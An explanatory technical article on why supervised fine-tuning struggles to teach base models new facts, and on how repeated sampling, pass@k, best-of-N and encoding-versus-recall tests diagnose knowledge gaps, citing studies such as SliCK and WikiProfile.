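# Why supervised fine-tuning often fails to teach a base model facts it lacks, and how knowledge gaps can be diagnosed

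## What does supervised fine-tuning change, and what does it mean for a model to know a fact?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base language model to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers collect prompts, pair each with an answer they approve of, and adjust the model until it tends to reproduce those answers. Some of the answers contain facts the model didn't learn from its earlier training text. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned such examples much more slowly than examples it could already answer, and that once it had learned them, it got more of the facts it previously knew wrong.

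### Pre-training and the base model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions or more. In pre-training, developers run the network on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The network predicts each token from the tokens before it, and training then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely.

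A network learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". To predict the next words well, the network has to assign high probability to "Virginia Woolf", so it learns to store the association in its parameters.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text and so may not answer a prompt. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with the GPT models, in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and continued with a similar request about the theory of gravity. SFT addresses this by training the model on prompts paired with responses. The training set can contain tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs. The model again learns to predict one token at a time, but only the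 response tokens count towards the loss, and the prompt serves as context. Developers usually add further training stages that use human preferences or automatically checked answers.

### What the SFT loss rewards

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the given answer, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. For one example the SFT loss is

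$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, given the correct earlier tokens. The term is zero when this probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Take two questions from the data of Gekhman and colleagues. One is "Who founded Science of Mind?", with the answer Ernest Holmes, which their base model produced reliably. The other is "Where is Benedict located?", with the answer Hubbard County, which it never produced. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives "Ernest" a probability of 0.9 and "Hubbard" a probability of 0.001. The corresponding terms of the loss are about 0.1 and 6.9. (Once "Hubbard" is in place "County" is easy to predict, so most of the loss on the unknown example falls on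 the token that carries the fact.)

The strength of the resulting push follows from a short calculation. A model first computes a raw score for each token, a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the target token and $z$ its logit, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p).$$

So the upward push is 0.1 on "Ernest" and 0.999 on "Hubbard". *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the push is greatest where the model is least confident in the training token, whatever the reason. The model may have a gap that the example could fill, or it may firmly predict something that the example contradicts. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by describing the target distribution that the loss trains the model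 to match. This target gives probability one to the token in the training answer and zero to every other token. But the model's low probability for a training token can also mean that the token is doubtful, or that it is only one of several good wordings.

The formula doesn't measure whether the model had any basis for the answer. If the training set had "Texas" in place of "Hubbard County", training would raise the probability of "Texas" in the same way. The model also gets no credit for "I don't know" unless that is the training answer, because any probability it assigns to those words is unavailable to the target.

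This alone does not show that SFT cannot teach facts, since pre-training uses the same loss and does teach them. Wang and colleagues even consider the strong push on improbable tokens an advantage when the aim is to teach new knowledge. The stages differ in other ways, mainly in the amount of data. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT is poorly suited to teaching new facts because a model needs extensive evidence to learn an association reliably, and the SFT stage is comparatively small. Whether this is right depends on how training works in practice and cannot be determined from the loss function.

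### Known and unknown facts

To test such claims, researchers need facts they can count. They usually work with triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Science of Mind, founder, Ernest Holmes) or (Benedict, location, Hubbard County). Gekhman and colleagues used EntityQuestions, a collection of closed-book questions made from triplets in the database Wikidata. The model must answer closed-book questions from its parameters, without documents or search.

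The format suits the purpose because each question has a short answer that a program can check. Knowing which county a town is in also gives a model almost no help in naming the founder of a movement, so a model that gets a new question right has almost certainly drawn on pre-training. The format differs from ordinary use, where an assistant's answer may run to several paragraphs and mix dozens of claims. Becker and colleagues had to separate such claims and check them one at a time.

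A model's answer also depends on the decoding method, because the model itself supplies only probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. Temperature sampling divides the logits by a number called the temperature, then draws tokens at random according to the resulting probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with four words and logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature 1, the top word has a probability of 0.44 and the second word 0.33. The top word's probability rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, which is nearly greedy. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely. Sampling can therefore produce an answer that greedy decoding never shows, if that answer ranks only slightly below the top.

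Gekhman and colleagues put each question to the base model many times, with different examples in the prompt to show it the format. Because the prompt varied, even the greedy answers could vary. The greedy answer for Science of Mind was always Ernest Holmes. For Benedict, the greedy answers included Louisiana and New Mexico, and the sampled answers included Washington and Texas, but Hubbard County never appeared.

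This defines knowledge by behaviour, so a model knows a fact if it generates the right answer when prompted. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model which sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with it, and they sort facts into four categories by how reliably the model answers correctly. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) treats failure over many samples as a sign that the knowledge is missing. Under this working definition, knowledge is a matter of degree and depends on the wording of the prompt and the number of attempts.

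### Three things "learned" can mean

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on the Benedict example and wants to know whether the model has learned the fact. The developer can use at least three tests, and a model can pass one and fail the next.

The easiest test of whether a model knows a fact is to ask it the training question again, word for word. Models pass this test after enough repetition. In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, the model answered 100% of its training examples correctly after 50 passes through the data, including those about facts it didn't know before fine-tuning. This shows only that the model now produces the trained answer when given the trained question.

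A harder test is to ask for the fact in different words, for instance "Which county is Benedict in?" *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tests this with invented countries and capitals, which could not have been in any model's earlier training data. The experiment mainly uses Pythia-410M, a small open model. One copy was first trained on 1,000 of these facts as plain statements ("The capital of A is B"). A second copy was trained on the same 1,000 facts in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B". Both copies were then trained in the same way on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

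Both copies supplied the new capitals more than 99% of the time when asked to complete the statement. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy that had seen only statements scored 0%, even after four times as much training on the new facts. The other copy scored 97.7%, although it too had seen the new capitals only in statements. The copy that scored 0% had therefore learned the facts but could not retrieve them from the list prompt.

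Some changes of wording do less damage. The copy trained only on statements still scored 88.5% on "The capital city of X is", and across many wordings its accuracy depended mostly on how closely the last few words before the answer matched the training sentence. The models in these experiments had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in much larger models is unknown. Testing only with the training wording will overstate what a model knows, while testing with a single unfamiliar wording may badly understate what it has stored.

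Drawing inferences from a new fact is even harder. Hubbard County is in Minnesota, so a model that has absorbed the new fact should be able to name the state of the county where Benedict lies. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several paraphrases of each altered fact, such as a person's new country of citizenship. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time. Shi then asked questions that required one more step, such as naming the head of state of that person's country of citizenship. The models answered about 30% of these correctly when they had to respond without writing out intermediate reasoning.

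That figure needs a baseline, because two-step questions are hard for language models even without fine-tuning. Shi's models scored 51–54% on the same kind of question when it was built from facts they had kept from pre-training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more extreme case. Small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but almost none that joined two, such as the birthday of someone's closest friend. The fair measure of fine-tuning's effect is therefore the drop from about half to under a third, not the shortfall from 100%.

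Even that comparison is imperfect, because Shi overwrote facts the models already had, and the old country can interfere with the new one. A fact that doesn't replace an older one, like Benedict's county, avoids this interference and might fare better. The task is also easier if the model may write out its steps, since it can first state the county and then answer an ordinary question about it.

### Two errors that share a name

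"Hallucination" normally means a false statement presented as fact, and Becker and colleagues use the word roughly that way, for claims that contradict the real world. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses it much more narrowly, for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so results under one definition do not carry over to the other.

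The narrow definition covers the loss of facts the model already knew. If a model named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind before fine-tuning and names someone else afterward, it has lost that fact or at least can no longer retrieve it. Kaplan and colleagues call this factual forgetting and attribute it to parameter changes that store new facts but distort old ones in the process.

When the model places Benedict in Texas, it is guessing. It hasn't lost the answer, because it never had it. The base model also guessed wrong, answering "Louisiana", so this kind of error can occur without fine-tuning. But SFT might make guessing more frequent or more confident. Becker and colleagues explain that a factual training example teaches the model both how to answer and which particular claims to make. When the base model doesn't know those claims, training rewards an answer that merely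 looks valid. They link this to a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that common training and evaluation methods reward answering under uncertainty and penalise admitting uncertainty.

The two processes can be hard to tell apart. A habit of answering without a basis could also cause the model to get questions wrong even when it has the answer, so a newly wrong answer about Science of Mind is not enough to tell which process produced it.

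Loss and guessing call for different measurements. To detect loss, researchers set aside facts the base model knew, keep them out of the fine-tuning data, and test the model on them before and after. Guessing shows up only on questions the base model could not answer. Accuracy alone can't detect it, because a wrong guess such as "Texas" and a refusal such as "I don't know" both score zero, so researchers have to count refusals separately. The choice of score also matters, because one of the measures that Becker and colleagues report treats a refusal as fully correct, so a model can raise its score by answering fewer questions.

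### The hypothesis that fine-tuning only teaches use

Much of this research starts from the view that pre-training supplies a model's knowledge and fine-tuning teaches the model to use it. The best-known version is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), which holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches the model which format to use when talking to users. Their main evidence was that they made a competitive assistant by fine-tuning a model on only about 1,000 good examples.

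Gekhman and colleagues support the claim about knowledge, but not the idea that only style and format remain to be taught. In their experiments, the choice of facts affected test scores even though the question format stayed the same. A model fine-tuned on facts that the base model got right only some of the time scored 43.6% on the full test set, compared with 40.5% for a model fine-tuned on facts that the base model always got right. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics have used this vagueness to argue against the hypothesis, citing tasks on which performance levels off only after a great deal of fine-tuning.

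Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "learned" means. If the hypothesis is that SFT cannot get a model to reproduce a new fact, it is false, as the 100% training accuracy shows. A weaker hypothesis is worth testing. Under this version, a model learns facts slowly through SFT, and it can recall them from fewer wordings of a question and draw fewer inferences from them than it can with facts from pre-training. Learning them also makes the model forget some of what it knew before.

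## How can repeated sampling show which facts a base model lacks?

To test this weaker hypothesis, researchers first have to separate the facts a base model has from the facts it lacks. They cannot tell these apart by inspecting the parameters, so they ask each question many times and count the correct answers. A hundred wrong answers are much better evidence that the model lacks a fact than one wrong answer, because a model can give the right answer a fair probability and still produce another. The strength of this evidence also depends on how the researchers sample and grade the answers.

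### Sorting facts with SliCK

Gekhman and colleagues call their procedure SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They put four solved examples before each question, all about the same relation as the question. For instance, the prompt for "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" first gives the occupations of four other people, each as a question with a short answer.

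For each question they did the following:

1. They drew ten different sets of four examples at random, which gave ten prompts.
2. They took the model's greedy answer to each prompt.
3. They sampled 16 more answers to each prompt at temperature 0.5, drawing every token from the 40 most likely.
4. They compared all 170 answers with the one in the database, and worked out the fraction correct separately for the 10 greedy and the 160 sampled answers.

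These two fractions determine the category.

| Category | Rule | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers are correct | Founder of Science of Mind: Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | Capital of Toledo District: Punta Gorda (the greedy answers also included Belmopan) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | Occupation of Scott McGrew: journalist (the greedy answers included film director and actor) | 17% |
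| Unknown | No answer is correct | Location of Benedict: Hubbard County | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues report these shares for EntityQuestions. Their counts for the 81,700 training questions give slightly different shares of 24, 25, 17 and 34%.

A single answer out of 160 can decide whether a fact is labelled WeaklyKnown or Unknown, so it matters whether the labels predict anything. There is no list of what the model truly knows to check them against, so Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model and tested it on labelled facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples, the model answered 98.4% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 69.9% of the MaybeKnown, 12.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.0% of the Unknown. Accuracy on the Unknown questions was at most 3.2% in all the models they compared this way. The labels therefore put facts in the right order.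 But low accuracy on a whole group doesn't show that every fact in it has left no trace in the model, since a group of facts that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts would also score about 1%.

They also tried P(True), a method that takes less computation. The researcher shows the model the correct answer, asks whether it is true or false, and measures the probability the model assigns to "true". When they used low P(True) to label the same share of questions Unknown as SliCK had, the fine-tuned model answered many more of those questions correctly than it did SliCK's Unknown questions. They describe this comparison as preliminary. If it holds up, it justifies some of the extra computation for SliCK, which required more than 15 million generated answers for the full dataset.

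### Success rate and pass@k

The simplest summary of repeated sampling is the success rate, $c/n$, where $c$ is the number of correct answers out of $n$. Another common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 programming problems and ran each generated program against automatic checks.

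One could estimate pass@k by drawing $k$ answers and seeing whether any is correct, but the result would vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem, more than the largest $k$ they were interested in, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ answers, and the numerator counts the ways to choose $k$ wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that $k$ randomly chosen answers are all wrong. For a whole benchmark, one averages the result over the problems.

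Suppose a model gives 20 answers to a question and 2 are correct. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20, and 8,568 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is $1 - 8568/15504 = 0.447$. A simpler formula, which uses only the success rate of 0.1, gives $1-(1-0.1)^5 = 0.410$. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased downward. Because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function of $p$, errors in the estimated success rate raise the average of $(1-p)^k$, which is then subtracted from 1.

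The formula needs independent answers to the same prompt and an $n$ that is reasonably large compared with $k$, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. If $n$ equals $k$, the estimate for a single question can only be 0 or 1.

With $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, so pass@1 equals the success rate. For larger $k$ they are different measures, but *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* uses "pass@N" to mean the success rate, the fraction of N runs in which the model is correct. The same 20 answers, with 2 correct, have a success rate of 0.1 but a pass@10 of 0.763 under the standard definition. With a cutoff of 0.2, this fact would count as missing under the paper's definition and as known under the standard one.

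### What best-of-N adds

A high pass@k means that the right answer turns up among the attempts, but the model may still be unable to tell which attempt is right. Best-of-N tests whether it can. The researcher draws N answers, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is often a measure of the model's own confidence, such as the probability it assigned to the answer.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is what best-of-k would achieve if an oracle picked the sample. Real selection methods can do much worse. One of their models solved 37.7% of the programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems, but picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5%. Taking the most common answer has the same weakness. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) examined 500 problems with 256 sampled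 answers each. The correct answer was among the samples for nearly 90% of the problems, but was the most common answer for only about 45%.

Factual questions show a similar gap. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sample with the highest probability answered 22.3%. Choosing a correct sample whenever there was one would have answered 44.3%. So for about 22% of the questions, the models produced a correct answer at least once but gave a higher probability to a wrong one.

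One of these questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. "Volvo" should therefore appear about a dozen times in 1,000 samples, but choosing the most probable answer will return "BMW".

If pass@k and best-of-N are both low, the model neither produces the fact nor ranks it above other answers. If only best-of-N is low, the model may occasionally guess the right answer, or it may have a weak memory of the fact that stronger associations override. The two measures alone can't distinguish these cases.

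The gain from best-of-N also depends on how candidate answers are scored. Selecting by probability mostly repeats what greedy decoding already shows, so it gained only about one point in *Inside-Out*. A score from a separate judgement of each answer can be more informative. In the same paper, Gekhman and colleagues found that P(True) ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than generation probability did, for every model and relation.

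### The blind-knowledge rule

*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* combines the two measures into one rule. The procedure starts from training examples that a model still gets wrong after fine-tuning and extracts factual triplets from them. It then puts those triplets to the base model. A triplet $k$ counts as "blind knowledge" if

$$\text{pass@}10(k) < 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{BoN-5 Acc}(k) < 0.1,$$

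where BoN-5 stands for best-of-5.

Here "pass@10" means the fraction of ten runs that are correct, so the first condition allows zero or one correct answer. Under the standard definition, the rule would be far stricter: a pass@10 below 0.2 requires a per-run success rate below about 2.2%, because $1-(1-0.022)^{10}$ is roughly 0.2.

The first condition in the paper's definition is lenient. If a base model gives the right answer one time in ten, it will produce at most one correct answer in ten runs 74% of the time, so such a fact would usually meet the condition. SliCK's 160 samples, however, would almost certainly include a correct answer, and the fact would be classed as known. The second condition can keep such a fact from being classed as unknown, but only if the model is more confident in its rare correct answer than in its wrong ones.

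The second condition is harder to interpret because the rule does not specify the number of rounds. One round of best-of-5 yields one selected answer, which is right or wrong, so its accuracy is 0 or 1, and "below 0.1" means that the answer was wrong. An accuracy above zero but below 0.1 would take more than ten rounds, or over 50 answers. The rule also does not specify the prompt, temperature or grading method, all of which can change the result.

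The same paper has another test for whether the base model has the knowledge behind an example, which requires an accuracy above 0.8 without solved examples in the prompt. A fact that the model gets right half the time fails this test but does not count as blind. "Blind" is therefore best read as "rarely answered correctly in a small sample", which is a weaker claim than SliCK's "Unknown" and much weaker than "absent".

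### How many samples are enough?

If each draw is independent and has probability $p$ of giving the correct answer, the chance of missing it $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, ten samples all miss it 90% of the time, and 160 samples all miss it 20% of the time. If 1,000 facts all had this success rate, SliCK's sampled answers would include no correct answer for about 200 of them.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate after $n$ failures. To find the largest $p$ that would still produce $n$ failures 5% of the time, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms. Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small, the limit is roughly $3/n$. This is a 95% confidence limit, and it applies to one fact at a time. (For small $n$ the shortcut is a little high: after ten failures the exact limit is 26%, not 30%.)

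Studies differ widely in how many answers they sample per question. Kaplan and colleagues used SliCK's categories but ran each question only 20 times, so an "Unknown" label in their work is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact than it is in the original study.

| Procedure | Answers per fact | Chance of missing an answer with probability 1% | Upper limit on the success rate if all are wrong |
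|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, as in the blind-knowledge rule | 10 | 90% | about 30% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 20 | 82% | about 15% |
| SliCK, sampled answers only | 160 | 20% | about 1.9% |
| *Inside-Out* | 1,000 | 0.004% | about 0.3% |

A model that never gives the correct answer in repeated samples may still have some chance of producing it, which matters for any claim that the model later learned a new fact. If the model already had a 10% chance of producing the answer, 20 samples would all miss it 12% of the time, and later fine-tuning might only strengthen an existing association. Larger samples make this less likely, but no finite number of failures can show that the chance is zero. Even with 1,000 samples per question, the models in *Inside-Out* never produced a correct answer to 56% of the questions.

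The figures for SliCK are also too optimistic, because its 160 answers come from only ten prompts, with 16 answers to each. If a model always answered a question correctly with one prompt in twenty and never with the others, its average success rate would be 5%, and 160 independent draws would almost certainly include a correct answer. Ten prompts would miss it 60% of the time, since the 16 answers to a given prompt would all be right or all wrong. In this extreme case SliCK has only ten independent observations, and the upper limit goes back to about 30%.

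Kaplan and colleagues drew three new examples at random for every run. Their 20 runs would miss this hypothetical fact only 36% of the time, despite using an eighth as many sampled answers. Real facts presumably lie between the two extremes. For the same number of answers, using many prompts with few samples each is safer than using few prompts with many samples each.

### Lucky guesses

More samples reduce the risk of overlooking a fact the model knows but increase the risk of counting a lucky guess as knowledge. SliCK classifies a fact as known if even one sampled answer is right. This is reasonable when there are thousands of plausible answers, but much less so when there are 20.

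Suppose a model knows that a question calls for a music genre but not which one, and picks at random from 20 genres. Each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, so 160 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one, and SliCK would label the fact WeaklyKnown. If the question instead called for a name, and the model picked at random from 1,000 names, 160 attempts would have only a 15% chance of including the right one. SliCK would therefore usually give the two facts different labels, even though the model knows neither.

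The counts from EntityQuestions fit this pattern. All ten greedy answers were correct for only about 3% of the questions on what type of music an artist plays, and for about 3% of those on the artist's record label, so by this measure the model's knowledge of the two was about equal. Yet it never produced the right answer for 52% of the record labels, compared with 26% of the genres. Guessing genres from a short list would explain the difference, although an artist's name may also hint at the genre. Questions about which country a place is in have an even lower Unknown share, about 5%, but 56% of those facts were HighlyKnown, so much of the low figure probably reflects knowledge.

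*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about reasoning problems. It warns that a very large $k$ gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck, and recommends values between 2 and 32. That advice suits comparisons between models but not a search for facts that a model lacks, because a small number of attempts would miss too many weak memories. A better remedy is to choose questions that are hard to guess, as Gekhman and colleagues did in *Inside-Out* by keeping only four relations with many possible answers. A researcher who needs the other relations could estimate how often guessing succeeds, for example by checking how often the model's answers about one artist match the genre of another, and require a success rate clearly above that.

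Multiple-choice questions make guessing much easier. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, wrote questions about events after the release of OLMo 2, a family of open models. They asked three OLMo 2 models each question 11 times in open form, and discarded any question that a model answered correctly even once. When the same models were given the remaining questions in multiple-choice form, they got between 33% and 44% right. The models could not have read about the events, so this accuracy must come from guessing and from ruling out unlikely options.

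*LUMOS* also doesn't rely on samples alone. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Ye and colleagues could search it and count how often the subject of a question appears. Such a search can show that a fact was absent from the training text, which sampling can't, but not that the model learned a fact that was present. It is also impossible when the training data is secret. Ye and colleagues warn that their filter selects questions these particular models fail, so the remaining set may not represent new events in general. The same caution applies to any collection of Unknown facts, including SliCK's.

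### Prompt, temperature and grader

The examples in the prompt affect a base model's answer, even when they all concern the same relation as the question. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by repeating their labelling with fewer than ten sets of examples. The fine-tuned model later correctly answered more of the questions labelled Unknown, so those labels were less reliable.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also affect which facts it recalls. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that this substantially raises pass@k on closed-book questions even at high $k$, so models reach some answers they practically never give directly. The wording of the instruction has a smaller effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by 1.1% on one set of trivia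 questions and 1.3% on a set of search queries. These models were trained to reason, and a base model may benefit less. Still, the results are a reason to read "Unknown" as "not produced under these prompts", especially since *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes such gains mainly to better access to facts the model had already stored.

Temperature can greatly change how often a correct answer appears. Suppose a question has four possible one-token answers with probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1% at temperature 1, and the last is correct. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, which squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to one. The correct answer falls from 1% to about 0.02%, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 160 samples drops from 80% to about 3%. SliCK also restricts sampling to the 40 likeliest tokens, so the model can't produce an answer if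 one of its tokens ranks lower than that. The limit of $3/n$ therefore applies to the success rate at the chosen settings, not to the probabilities the model itself assigns.

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help when only one has to be right. This suggests that a search for weakly known facts should use a higher temperature than SliCK's 0.5. But a higher temperature also makes guesses more varied, so the model is more likely to guess correctly by chance when a question has few plausible answers.

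Finally, the method needs a way to grade the sampled answers. SliCK uses exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the one in the database. To see how often this rejects good answers, Gekhman and colleagues examined 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were more general or more specific than the database's answer. For example, exact match would reject "Minnesota" as the location of Benedict, even though Benedict is in that state.

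The share of Unknown labels that are wrong can differ from the 10% error rate among rejected answers. If a model phrases a correct answer in several ways, one may match, and the fact won't be labelled Unknown. But if it uses the same unaccepted phrase all 170 times, more sampling won't help. In the Volvo question, the database's answer is "Volvo Buses", which Gemma-2-9B never produced in 1,000 attempts, so exact match would have labelled the fact Unknown. *Inside-Out* used another language model as the grader, and it accepted "Volvo". It is doubtful that this answer reflects knowledge, since the word appears in the question.

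A more lenient grader can instead label unknown facts as known. If a fact counts as unknown only when every sampled answer is wrong, wrongly accepting one answer is enough to cause this error, and a larger sample gives the grader more distinct answers to misjudge.

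## When does a wrong answer not mean that the fact is missing?

Even with better grading and more samples, a researcher learns only how a model answers the question asked. A model may fail to name the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig. The fact is then in the parameters, but the model doesn't retrieve it when asked the first question.

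If the Benedict fact is out of reach in this way, fine-tuning on it may only make it easier to retrieve.

### Encoding and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, offers a way to tell whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it, without looking inside the model. The researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

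Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it saw in training. In one, the model reads the article up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue. In the other, it reads the same passage with a direct question in place of the last sentence. Four more test whether the model knows the fact without the article. Two ask for the bassist, and two give Paterson's name and ask for the band. Each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the previous four.

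Calderon and colleagues put the questions to 13 models and drew eight answers to each at temperature 1. Another language model graded the answers. With $c$ correct and $i$ incorrect answers, a question's score is

$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i},$$

which leaves out the few answers that were only partly right or impossible to grade. A model passes a question if the score is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and it knows the fact only if it passes all four knowledge questions.

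The researchers ran the knowledge questions with and without thinking, meaning text the model generates before its answer. They always ran the encoding questions without it, because thinking may let a model derive a fact it never stored. They used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encodes the fact? | Knows the fact? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma3-27B |
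|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but its results and Google's August 2026 summary give 26–34%.) GPT-5.2 had encoded only 92%, so a newer model doesn't always score higher.

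Larger models mainly had fewer encoding failures. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma3, an open model family from Google, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model could not reliably retrieve many of the additional facts it had encoded.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the scoring rules, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose the questions were equally hard and a model had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time, but all four only 66% of the time.

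GPT-5 passed all four knowledge questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, but it passed both direct questions, which ask in the direction of the source text, for 83%. A researcher who asks only direct questions should therefore expect GPT-5 to fail to recall about 17% of its encoded facts, not 35%.

The encoding test can also count facts that the model hasn't encoded, because the passage before the answer, which averages 116 words, may help the model guess. The passage about the band Love and Money gives its city, genre, founding year and three of its members. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that should be hard to guess, and Gemma3-1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But a large model has learned more about related people and places, so it may guess better from the same passage.

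Above all, the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise in their training text. Calderon and colleagues deliberately looked for facts that models probably encode, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. Their 95–98% figure therefore doesn't apply to facts about a company's internal products or last month's news, which are much more likely to be missing.

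### Rare facts and reversed questions

A model can encode a fact about an obscure subject and still fail to recall it directly, though researchers have often attributed errors about such subjects to a lack of capacity to store the facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

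Ten of the 13 models had a much larger gap in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma3 models, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, popularity made a large difference to encoding. Many fine-tuning experiments use models of about this size, so when one of these models fails on an obscure fact, the fact may well be missing.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direction of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. But in multiple-choice form, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

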